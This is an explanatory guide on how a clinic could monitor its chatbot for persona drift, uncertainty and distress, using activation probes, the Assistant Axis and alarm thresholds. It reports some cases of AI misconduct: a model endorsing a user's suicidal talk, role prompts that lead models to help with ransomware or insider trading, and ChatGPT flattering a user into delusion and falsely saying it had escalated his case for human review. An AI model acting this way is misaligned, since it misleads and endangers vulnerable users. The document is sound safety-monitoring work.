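1. A small language model reads summaries of the existing trees and decides whether the message continues the current topic, returns to an old one or starts a new one.
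2. The system uses the embeddings to find the most similar earlier point in the chosen tree.
3. If that point is similar enough and lies earlier in the current line of discussion or on another branch, a language model decides whether to stay on the current branch, switch to another or begin a new one.
4. The main model receives the full text of the current branch and only summaries of everything else.

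For the patient with the recipe, the system would start a recipe tree and then return to the booking tree, which still holds all the details of Friday's appointment. A detector could label each tree once as familiar or unfamiliar, so it would not need to fire when she returns to booking.

Hu and colleagues tested the system on 405 conversations of 10 to 25 rounds, each ending in a task that depended on earlier details. GPT-4.1 completed 88.9% of the checkpoints with the tree and 86.0% with the whole conversation as plain text. Llama 3.1 70B completed 71.4% with the tree and 65.1% with the plain text. The tree also roughly halved the amount of text the models processed, but added about one second to each response. With only the last four turns, GPT-4.1 completed 55.2%, which is a reason not to save money by giving a detector a short window.

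These results measure task completion, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether the trees help to detect drift. The trees might hide some drift. A patient's remark that she can't sleep could end up in a tree about opening hours, and her cancellation in a tree about appointments. If the summary of the first tree leaves out the remark, the model will treat the cancellation as routine.

### Summaries written for safety

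By 2025, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards worked in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). Its May 2026 update addresses this with notes used only for safety and by training ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs when it interprets a later request in cases involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others.

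Sometimes the warning signs appear in one conversation and the worrying request in another. For these cases, OpenAI has a separate model write "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier context. ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a summary and how long it should be taken into account.

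OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations in which the risk became clear only gradually. It measured how often the model gave the required safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how good the resulting system is. A 50% improvement could take the model from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The test also scores only the reply, so a failure could mean that the model failed to detect the signs or detected them but responded badly.

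OpenAI checked the summaries separately in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because errors in a summary can carry over into later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't harm everyday quality, but it doesn't show how often the system wrongly treats someone as at risk.

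The clinic can apply the idea on a smaller scale by keeping a running note of details like "said she can't sleep" and "cancelled all future appointments", and giving it to the judge with each new message. The judge would then still have those details when a patient reopens the chat at 2 a.m.

### Detecting a change of register

A topic detector will usually miss a change of register. For example, if a patient cancels her appointments because she "won't be needing them", an intent classifier would probably choose "cancel" with high confidence.

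Synthetic training data does little to fill this gap. Sreedhar and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort their off-topic messages by the kind of rule each one broke. Rules about tone or style accounted for 22.5% of the violations in the messages people wrote, but only 4% in the synthetic ones. NVIDIA's topic-control model accepts written rules about tone as well as topic, but it was trained on synthetic conversations that probably contained few violations of tone or style rules. It also labels only the user's messages, so it would not flag an assistant that began to talk like a close friend.

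A program can still look for signs of register in the text:

| Register | Signs in the text | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Confiding | Statements about feelings or loneliness; messages that get longer; asking whether the assistant cares | Patients also describe symptoms personally and at length |
| Role-play | Actions between asterisks; invented names; requests to stay in character | A parent may use a story to prepare a child for a needle |
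| Grandiosity | Claims of a special mission, secret knowledge or unusual powers | Jokes, song lyrics, ordinary religious language |

Combinations of signs are more informative than single signs. THE Journal reports one of OpenAI's examples, a user who feels invincible after going without sleep. Either sign alone may have an ordinary cause, such as a new baby or a passed exam, but together they can indicate mania. A list of keywords can't easily capture this, which favours using a judge that reads the whole conversation and follows guidance from clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted. Like the later tests, this measures the model's replies, not how many distressed users it recognised.

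The signs also vary by language. A program that counts the word "I" as evidence of confiding will undercount in Spanish, where "estoy cansada" ("I'm tired") needs no pronoun. The Turkish phrase "ciğerim yanıyor" can express grief but literally means "my lungs are burning" or "my liver is burning." If the clinic translates messages into English before checking them, its detector may report a physical symptom and miss the grief. Even within one language, "God has given me a task" might be a symptom in one patient and ordinary speech in another's church.

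Chua and colleagues worked mainly in English, and Rodrigues and Vas only in English, so the clinic can't use their figures to predict how well a detector will work with its Turkish-speaking patients. To find out, it needs people who speak Turkish, and preferably know the community, to label real messages from those patients.

Comparing a patient's messages with her own earlier ones also helps. Someone who has always written warmly and at length is less of a concern than someone who used to send five words and now sends a page. But this only works if the clinic has earlier messages, and a patient in despair may be writing to it for the first time.

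## Detecting drift from inside the model

The model's internal computation provides evidence that the text of a conversation lacks. It can show a shift away from the assistant's usual character, or uncertainty about a fact, which may indicate a weak area. The clinic can ask any chatbot the same question several times, but it can read activations only if the clinic or its supplier runs the model on computers they control.

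### Signs of doubt

Stated confidence is the easiest sign to collect. After the assistant answers, the software asks it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Alternatively, the software asks whether the answer is true and reads the probability the model gives to the word "True". But the model produces its rating the same way it produces its answer, by predicting likely text, so a rating of 95 is meaningful only if someone has checked that about 95% of answers with that rating are right.

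Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers disagree. The software asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "fast for eight hours" and "eat nothing in the eight hours before" count as the same. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is

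*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Suppose the clinic asks the model eight times how long a patient should fast before her blood test. The model answers eight hours four times, twelve hours twice, and no fasting twice. The shares are ½, ¼ and ¼, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, on a scale from 0 if all eight answers match to 3 if they all differ. The clinic could send every question that scores above 1 to a nurse, but it would pay for eight replies each time a patient needs one.

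A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To train one, the clinic would collect questions, record the activations at the end of each answer, and have a clinician mark the answers right or wrong. The probe learns which activation patterns accompany wrong answers. Running it adds little computation because the model already produces the activations.

### When the model is consistently wrong

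If all eight answers are to skip the blood thinner, the entropy is 0, even if that advice is wrong for this patient. Repeated sampling shows how widely the model spreads its probability across answers. If the model has learned a common mistake from its training text, it may put nearly all its probability on that mistake, and asking again will only repeat it.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested error detectors on mistakes that a model repeats and on mistakes that vary between samples. For each of a set of science and trivia questions, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more. They called an error self-consistent if the most likely answer was wrong and the other 15 meant the same thing.

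The table gives their AUROC results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked | 0.76 | 0.63 |
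| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the methods that need no training, but it did slightly worse than chance when the errors were self-consistent. The probe did better on those errors but still lost accuracy. It lost more when Tan and colleagues trained it on trivia and tested it on science. A clinic that trained a probe on parking questions and relied on it for questions about medicines could see a similar loss.

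Across Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

Low uncertainty alone is a poor reason to treat a subject as familiar, because a model can be consistently wrong. A second model can help because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen 2.5 14B consistently got wrong. The method in the last row of the table has another model read the question and answer, and trains a probe on that model's activations too. A clinic without access to activations could instead have a different company's model check the answer, though the experiment did not test this.

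### Whether models hold back

An assistant's weak areas would be less dangerous if it said when it didn't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models do this, using 20 datasets that include questions without a definite answer. In one question, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it.

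Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to near zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Size made almost no difference among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Training for reasoning made results worse, with two such models abstaining 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt that their final answers omitted.

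That suggests a detector could use the model's reasoning instead of its reply. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried this, the detector also flagged more of the questions that were answerable, particularly for a model whose training encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length. A probe may be a better way to detect doubt that the reply leaves out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, even when their replies omit this.

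Reasoning may not always be harmful. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gives models conflicting evidence from different media, and eight of the ten models tested made better decisions about whether to abstain when they wrote out their reasoning steps. The results may disagree partly because asking a model to reason step by step is different from training it on problems that reward a definite answer.

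The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, but more recent tests also find large differences between models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the models' training, obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. Their score combines how often a model abstains or qualifies its answer, how often it avoids an unqualified falsehood, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it answers. The 14 models they analysed scored from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all could find information that was in a supplied document.

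Models that declined to answer more often did not reliably give more accurate confidence ratings, though 14 models are too few to settle the point. Şenol and colleagues also switched reasoning off, so the scores may not apply to products that use it. An operator should check both abilities, because an assistant that often declines to answer may still give misleading confidence ratings when it does answer.

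The wording of a question also affects how often models accept made-up names. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, including the medicine-like "Clutterine". Six small open models wrongly went along with 16.2% of questions about whether such a thing exists and 33.4% of questions about what it means. A patient who asks whether to take Clutterine before her test has already assumed that it exists. The clinic's software could first ask the model, in a separate query, whether a medicine by that name exists.

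That check would catch only some inventions, and the models differed widely. Gemma 3 12B answered 73.3% of the questions, compared with 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. But Jung and Gonen found that models that declined to answer more often about invented concepts also tended to decline more often about real ones. A model that says "I don't know" to everything unusual would be safer when asked about Clutterine but less useful to a patient taking a rare medicine.

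### When a conversation changes what a probe measures

Most of these tests use single questions, but a probe's readings can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a role-play in which the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

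After the role-play, the probe still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but on questions about chakras it had reversed, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy changed in a similar way, falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones. Testing the model mid-conversation with a few general questions would therefore have missed the drift.

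Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, so they can't say how common such reversals are. The effect was much weaker when the model had read a science-fiction story instead of playing a role. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Both results suggest that the readings depend on the role the model is playing, which is a reason to measure the role as well.

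### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues combined the role measurements described in the first section into one direction, the Assistant Axis, which measures how close a model is to its default assistant character. They built one for each of their three models in five steps:

1. A language model wrote five system prompts for each of the 275 roles. The target model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
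2. Another model judged the answers. For the axis, the team kept those that fully played the role and didn't mention being an AI.
3. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of a role's remaining answers, which gave one list of numbers per role.
4. They made a similar list for the default assistant, using the same questions with neutral prompts such as "Respond as yourself" or no prompt at all.
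5. They subtracted the average of the role lists from the assistant's list.

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the measurement works. Suppose the assistant's average is (4, 5) and the average over all roles is (1, 1). The axis is the difference, (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that gives (0.6, 0.8). To find a reply's position, the software multiplies its activations by these numbers and adds the results:

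- Default assistant: 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4
- Average role: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4
- A new reply with activations (2, 2): 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8

The new reply is much closer to the average role than to the assistant. A detector could check the position at every turn and fire whenever it falls below a threshold. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, offers a public demonstration that shows the position while a person chats with a model.

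Shifts along the axis can cause changes of character as well as accompany them. When the team artificially pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models became more willing to claim other identities, and some invented names and birthplaces. A later section covers ways to control the model using the axis, including activation capping, which stops activations from moving too far from the assistant end.

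### Which conversations move the model

To see whether ordinary conversations cause drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the users. They tested coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they invented five users with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user so that the result wouldn't depend on one model.

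The models stayed close to the default assistant in coding and writing conversations but ended up much further from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users, none of whom was trying to break the model's rules.

In a separate case, a simulated user described a growing attachment to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama was cautious at first, saying it was there to provide assistance, but later wrote "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". Its position on the axis fell slowly during the conversation. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama failed to recognize the emergency and endorsed the idea.

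A booking conversation resembles coding help because the patient wants a specific task done, while the message at 2 a.m. resembles the therapy conversations. But the models in the drift experiment had no system prompt, and the clinic's assistant has instructions that may keep it closer to its usual character. The experiment's users were also simulated. People read every transcript to check that it sounded natural, but a simulated user may confide differently from a patient who can't sleep.

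None of the models used reasoning, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none was a frontier model, so their results don't show how far the systems in the most widely used products drift.

### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues next asked what made a model's position change. For each model, they embedded 15,000 user messages and used a regression to predict the position of the reply that followed. The message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply.

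They conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. This fits the second result, since the size of a move depends partly on its starting point, which the latest message doesn't reveal. But the regression did not include the previous position as a predictor, so it doesn't directly compare the two. In a long conversation about grief, most messages are about grief, so the latest one carries much information about those before it.

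The models stayed near the default when users asked for bounded, practical help, such as a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit. Low positions followed messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked it to describe inner experience, requested a particular authorial voice or disclosed something painful. One painful disclosure began with a pottery class and the user's shaking hands, so a topic detector could easily classify it as a message about hobbies.

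The regression is encouraging for operators who cannot access activations. If a message's embedding predicts most of the variation in position, a text detector trained to make that prediction might give a rough warning before the model replies. Someone with access to a similar model would have to produce the training data, and the warning could be wrong if the operator's model reacts differently.

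### How distance relates to harm

A position far from the default matters mainly if it makes bad replies more likely. Lu and colleagues tested this in Qwen 3 32B and the other models by giving each model a role and an unrelated question, then asking for something harmful, such as advice on a ransomware attack. They followed each of 2,750 opening exchanges with 440 harmful questions.

The model answered the harmful questions more often when the first reply was further from the assistant end (correlation of 0.39 to 0.52), so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The role itself also made a large difference. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

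Models near the assistant end very rarely answered the harmful questions, so a normal reading is some reassurance about this kind of harm. A low reading is a reason to check the conversation but not proof of harm, since many characters far from the assistant are harmless. Neither reading measures whether the model's advice about blood thinners is correct, because the model can give wrong advice in a polite, professional tone.

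The experiment also used role prompts rather than gradual drift to create distance, and it tested requests for dangerous help. It therefore gives only indirect evidence about how a model that has drifted during a conversation would answer a patient in despair. The Llama case is closer to that situation, but it is a single conversation.

Some researchers are trying to predict when a model will shift to undesirable output. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) uses a formula based on how closely the conversation so far matches desirable and undesirable output. The formula correctly predicted whether the shift would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. An earlier version, in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), was right in 16 of 18, but always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. So far, the formula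 has been tested on too few cases for a clinic to rely on it.

### How a model came back

If the latest message strongly influences the model's position, the right message might also bring it back. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The model's position dropped at once, and questions about the character's background lowered it further. Practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, raised it.

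After enough practical explanations, Qwen returned to the assistant's normal range. It had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but when the user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. Bounded, practical requests can therefore move a model towards its usual character, though here they didn't make its refusals reliable.

This was one conversation, and the model had taken on the character because the user told it to. Lu and colleagues say that the case doesn't show persona drift. It remains to be tested whether practical requests work as well after a model has drifted gradually during an emotional conversation.

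Another practical difficulty is that the clinic writes only the assistant's side of the conversation. The assistant can invite a bounded request by offering a specific task, such as checking the time of Thursday's appointment. That may suit someone who has wandered into a discussion of whether the assistant is conscious. But if a patient no longer sees the point of going on, the offer could return the assistant to its receptionist's manner and leave her without help. Any practical step the assistant offers her should make it easier to reach a person who can help.

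### Traits and mirroring

The Assistant Axis measures how far the model has moved but not what kind of character it has moved towards, as the angel and demon illustrate. Persona vectors are more specific because each is a direction in a model's activations for one trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Researchers find these vectors by starting from a description of the trait. Lu and colleagues built on this earlier method.

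*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested whether such scores matched the strength of a trait specified in a system prompt, on a five-level scale. They generally did, but the relationship was notably weak for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. This matters for the clinic, which would be more concerned about invented medical advice than a slightly sarcastic tone. Persona vectors can supplement the signs of doubt described above, but the evidence doesn't support using them as a replacement.

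A model may also take on the user's manner. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, from an ICLR 2026 workshop, measured personality traits in the activations of Gemma 2 27B over 2,940 simulated conversations. When simulated users had contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic, the model shifted towards each user's style without being instructed to. The difference between styles was 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations, so the two groups would barely overlap. It was statistically significant in 54% to 94% of topics, depending on the trait measure.

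The topic also had a strong effect, explaining 53% to 64% of the variation in the model's traits when users had no assigned personality. Creative writing and politics were at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic. A monitor that used one baseline for every topic could flag a normal change of subject as a change of character. The clinic would need to record separate baselines for how its assistant sounds when booking appointments and when giving bad news about availability, then compare each new conversation with the matching one.

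In the same work, simple text features and a separate language model's judgments both supported the finding that the activations shifted. So a clinic that can't read activations may be able to detect much of the mirroring from the replies alone.

### Using the axis in other languages

Other researchers have since built similar measures. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a comparable direction between the assistant and other characters to measure the effects of changing activations. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. In English, the rebuilt axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one. This supports the method used to construct the axis, but they didn't repeat the drift experiment.

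They then built an axis in each of 30 other languages, and these matched the English one less well. Similarity ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Chinese was an exception, at 0.621 despite its large share of web text. Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so chance variation is unlikely to explain most of Swahili's difference from English. Translation might explain some of it, because a language model translated all the prompts and nobody checked the translations.

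Yoo and colleagues also tried the English threshold that Lu's team had set for activation capping. The model's average default activations fell below it in all 30 other languages. An alarm set at that level would tend to fire on ordinary Spanish or Swahili conversations that had not drifted, and the mistake would be easy to miss because the alarm would not fire on ordinary English ones. A clinic with Turkish-speaking patients should set the threshold from measurements of its assistant's normal replies in Turkish.

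## Deciding when to step in

A detector scores each of the clinic's messages, but someone still has to decide how high the score must be before the software acts. If the threshold is too low, the software annoys patients who only want to move an appointment, and if it is too high, the assistant handles the blood thinner question or the message at 2 a.m. by itself.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that the conversation has left familiar ground, *F* the cost of a needless interruption and *M* the cost of a miss. If the software steps in, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the interruption is needless with probability 1 − *p*. If it stays out, its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Stepping in is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

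*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a needless interruption, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01. The clinic might use 0.10 for a mistake that a nurse can correct the next morning and 0.01 for signs of despair.

Both thresholds are far below one half, so the software will often interrupt conversations that are probably fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

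The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how harmful someone considers each mistake. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a clinic that steps in only when the risk is above 50% treats a missed case and a needless interruption as equally harmful, perhaps without meaning to. Its staff may find it easier to say how many needless interruptions they would accept to catch one patient in despair than to put a number on each harm. An answer of 99 gives the 0.01 threshold, though a later section discusses who is qualified to answer.

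*M* should include only the harm that stepping in would prevent. If a redirection would prevent a third of that harm, the ratio falls from 99 to 33 and the threshold rises to about 0.03. A more effective redirection therefore justifies stepping in earlier.

### Turning a score into a probability

The rule needs a probability, and a detector's score may not be one. Suppose the clinic trained its detector on equal numbers of messages on and off familiar ground, and nine out of ten messages that scored 0.9 in that mixture were off familiar ground. If only 2% of real messages are off familiar ground, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1. The odds after a score of 0.9 are then 9 to 49 instead of 9 to 1, so the probability that the message is off familiar ground is 9/58, or about 16%.

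Elkan proves a general version of this correction. The correction assumes that messages of each kind look the same in training and in use, which is doubtful for a detector trained on invented messages. The clinic can check by collecting real messages that scored around 0.9 and having staff count how many had left familiar ground.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the clinic's assistant handles 10,000 turns a day, and 2% of them are in unfamiliar domains. The detector flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

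- Off familiar ground: 200 turns, of which the detector catches 180.
- On familiar ground: 9,800 turns, of which it wrongly flags 490.

Only 180 of the 670 alarms (27%) are correct. The detector wrongly flags just a small share of familiar turns, but these mistakes make up most of the alarms because familiar turns outnumber unfamiliar ones 49 to 1.

The detector may still be worth using. If a miss does 9 units of harm and a needless interruption does 1, the threshold for stepping in is 10%, well below the 27% chance that an alarm is correct. Acting on every alarm results in 670 units of harm, 490 from false alarms and 180 from the 20 misses. Ignoring the detector results in 1,800.

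A detector's alarms are much less reliable for rarer dangers. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, the clinic would receive five such messages among its 10,000. A detector with the same error rates would catch four or five of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right, just below even the 0.01 threshold. A clinic's patients may differ from ChatGPT's users, so it should estimate its own rate before choosing a detector.

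False alarms also add up over a conversation. If each familiar turn has a 5% chance of triggering one, about 64% of conversations with 20 familiar turns will contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Cutting the rate to 1% per turn lowers that share to about 18%.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. They probably cluster, because a patient who writes long, personal messages may set off the detector repeatedly, while one who writes "Friday please" never does. Fewer conversations would then be interrupted, but the interruptions would fall on the same people. Most conversations are also shorter than 20 turns, and with two turns the figure is about 10%.

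### What needless interruptions cost

Complaints about ChatGPT suggest what these interruptions are like for users. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that passed some messages to a different model, a method explained in the next section. Users could not turn it off at the time. The Decoder reported that some users found the switching patronising and criticised OpenAI for not being open about when it happened. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes a paying customer who complained of "silent overrides".

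The most detailed account of what triggered the switch to a stricter model comes from a user, Lex (2025), whose *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, which the user had named Nexus. According to Lex, "Distil that last reply for me" went to the usual model, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the stricter one. Lex concludes that warmth alone triggered the switch. One pair of messages from one person's chats can't establish that, especially since the conversations before them may also have differed.

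Whether that switch was a false alarm depends on what OpenAI wanted to detect. The company had first described the system as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", and a cheerful request for a summary plainly doesn't fit that description. After the complaints began, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system covered "sensitive and emotional topics". Under that wider description, the detector may have worked as intended, and users were objecting to what OpenAI had chosen to detect. An operator has to decide what its system should detect before it can count false alarms.

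Some users describe harm more serious than annoyance. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, one person says that ChatGPT had twice saved their life, but that confiding in it now brings up phone numbers for helplines they have already tried and found cold. Nobody has verified the account, and people who were glad of the numbers have less reason to post, so complaints can't show how often this happens. They still give the clinic a reason not to assume that *F* is small for a patient in distress. A patient who feels rebuffed may also stop mentioning how she feels, which would give the detector less evidence.

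### Ways to reduce false alarms

Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but misses more drift. Operators have several other options, which differ most in how they handle danger that appears in a single message, such as "Cancel Thursday, and everything after it. I won't be needing them."

The software could wait for two flags in a row before stepping in. If errors are independent, the chance of false alarms on two given consecutive familiar turns is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The share of familiar 20-turn conversations that are interrupted falls from 64% to about 4%. When drift lasts exactly two turns, the detector flags both 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a single turn. The assistant also answers one message unaided before the software can act, and if the patient sends only the cancellation message and leaves, the software never steps in.

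A running total catches drift that builds up slowly. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) argues for scoring the whole session, because every turn can stay below the threshold while the conversation becomes unsafe. Suppose the clinic keeps 80% of the old total at each turn, adds the new score, and steps in when the total reaches 1. Scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 give totals of 0.30, 0.64, 0.91 and 1.23, so the software steps in on the fourth turn. A threshold of 0.7 for single messages would have missed this drift. But if one message scores 0.95 in an otherwise calm conversation, the total may not reach 1.

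Without that gradual forgetting, small scores would eventually add up to an alarm in any long conversation. The clinic also needs test conversations of similar length, or it could mistake a detector of long chats for a detector of drift. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* found this flaw in CoSafe, a set of 1,800 test sessions. Every risky session had three user turns and every safe one had one, so a detector could get a perfect score just by counting turns.

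A two-stage system can act on a single message. A low-compute detector reads every message, and a more careful language-model judge reads only the ones the detector flags. Suppose the judge confirms 95% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. The table compares a day at the clinic with and without the judge. It also includes a version with a lower threshold for the detector, which then catches 98% of drift but raises false alarms on 20% of familiar turns.

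| Design | Turns the judge reads | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Detector, then judge | 670 | 171 | 49 | 78% |
| Looser detector, then judge | 2,156 | 186 | 196 | 49% |

Adding the judge removes nine in ten false alarms but also loses nine true ones. With the looser detector and the judge, the clinic catches more drift than with the original detector alone and has fewer than half as many false alarms, but it pays for the judge to read over three times as many turns. If the detector misses the cancellation message, the message never reaches the judge, so the looser setting is safer for dangers like this.

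These figures depend on the two stages making independent mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two prompts to the same underlying model tend to fail on the same inputs and are "one detector with extra latency". A probe on the model's activations and a separate language model should have fewer failures in common. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work on detecting misuse in which that combination kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

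The clinic can also make the first response mild, so that a false alarm does little damage. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by Horvitz, describes LookOut, a Microsoft system that estimated the probability that someone reading an email wanted to schedule an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Asking usually does less harm than a wrong action but is less useful than the right one, so the system needs one threshold for asking and a higher one for acting.

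For the clinic, suppose a needless redirection carries a penalty of 1 and a miss carries a penalty of 9, as before. A needless question carries a penalty of 0.1, and a question when the conversation really has drifted carries a penalty of 1, because it delays help. The policy with the lowest expected penalty is then to do nothing when the probability of drift is below about 1%, ask when it is between 1% and 47%, and redirect when it is above 47%. An alarm with a 27% chance of being right should therefore lead to a question such as "Is this about your medicines or your appointment?"

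That policy depends on the patient answering. If a patient in despair reads a clarifying question and closes the chat, the question has prevented nothing and the loss is the full 9. Asking is then never better than doing nothing, and the threshold for redirecting returns to 10%. When a message may be the patient's last, even a mild response should include help, such as a crisis line's number alongside the cancellation.

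The clinic can combine these options. It might act at once when the judge confirms signs of despair in a message, and keep a running total to catch slower changes. Each added detector brings its own false alarms, so the clinic should measure the combined false-alarm rate as well as each detector's.

### When nobody acts on the signal

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, came to believe while talking with ChatGPT that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on it. The exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

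Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on ChatGPT's conversation with Brooks and reports that they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI had developed these classifiers in research with MIT and released them publicly. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique.

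Those percentages need a comparison with ordinary conversations, because a classifier that flags most messages everywhere would be useless as an alarm. It's also unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on live conversations at the time. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Either way, the ability to detect the problem didn't protect Brooks, who broke free after about three weeks with help from another chatbot. If the flags had triggered a response, waiting for two in a row would have delayed it only slightly in a conversation of that length.

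Brooks also tried to report the problem himself. ChatGPT told him that it had escalated the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. Adler reports that when Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, an early reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the system responds to people in distress.

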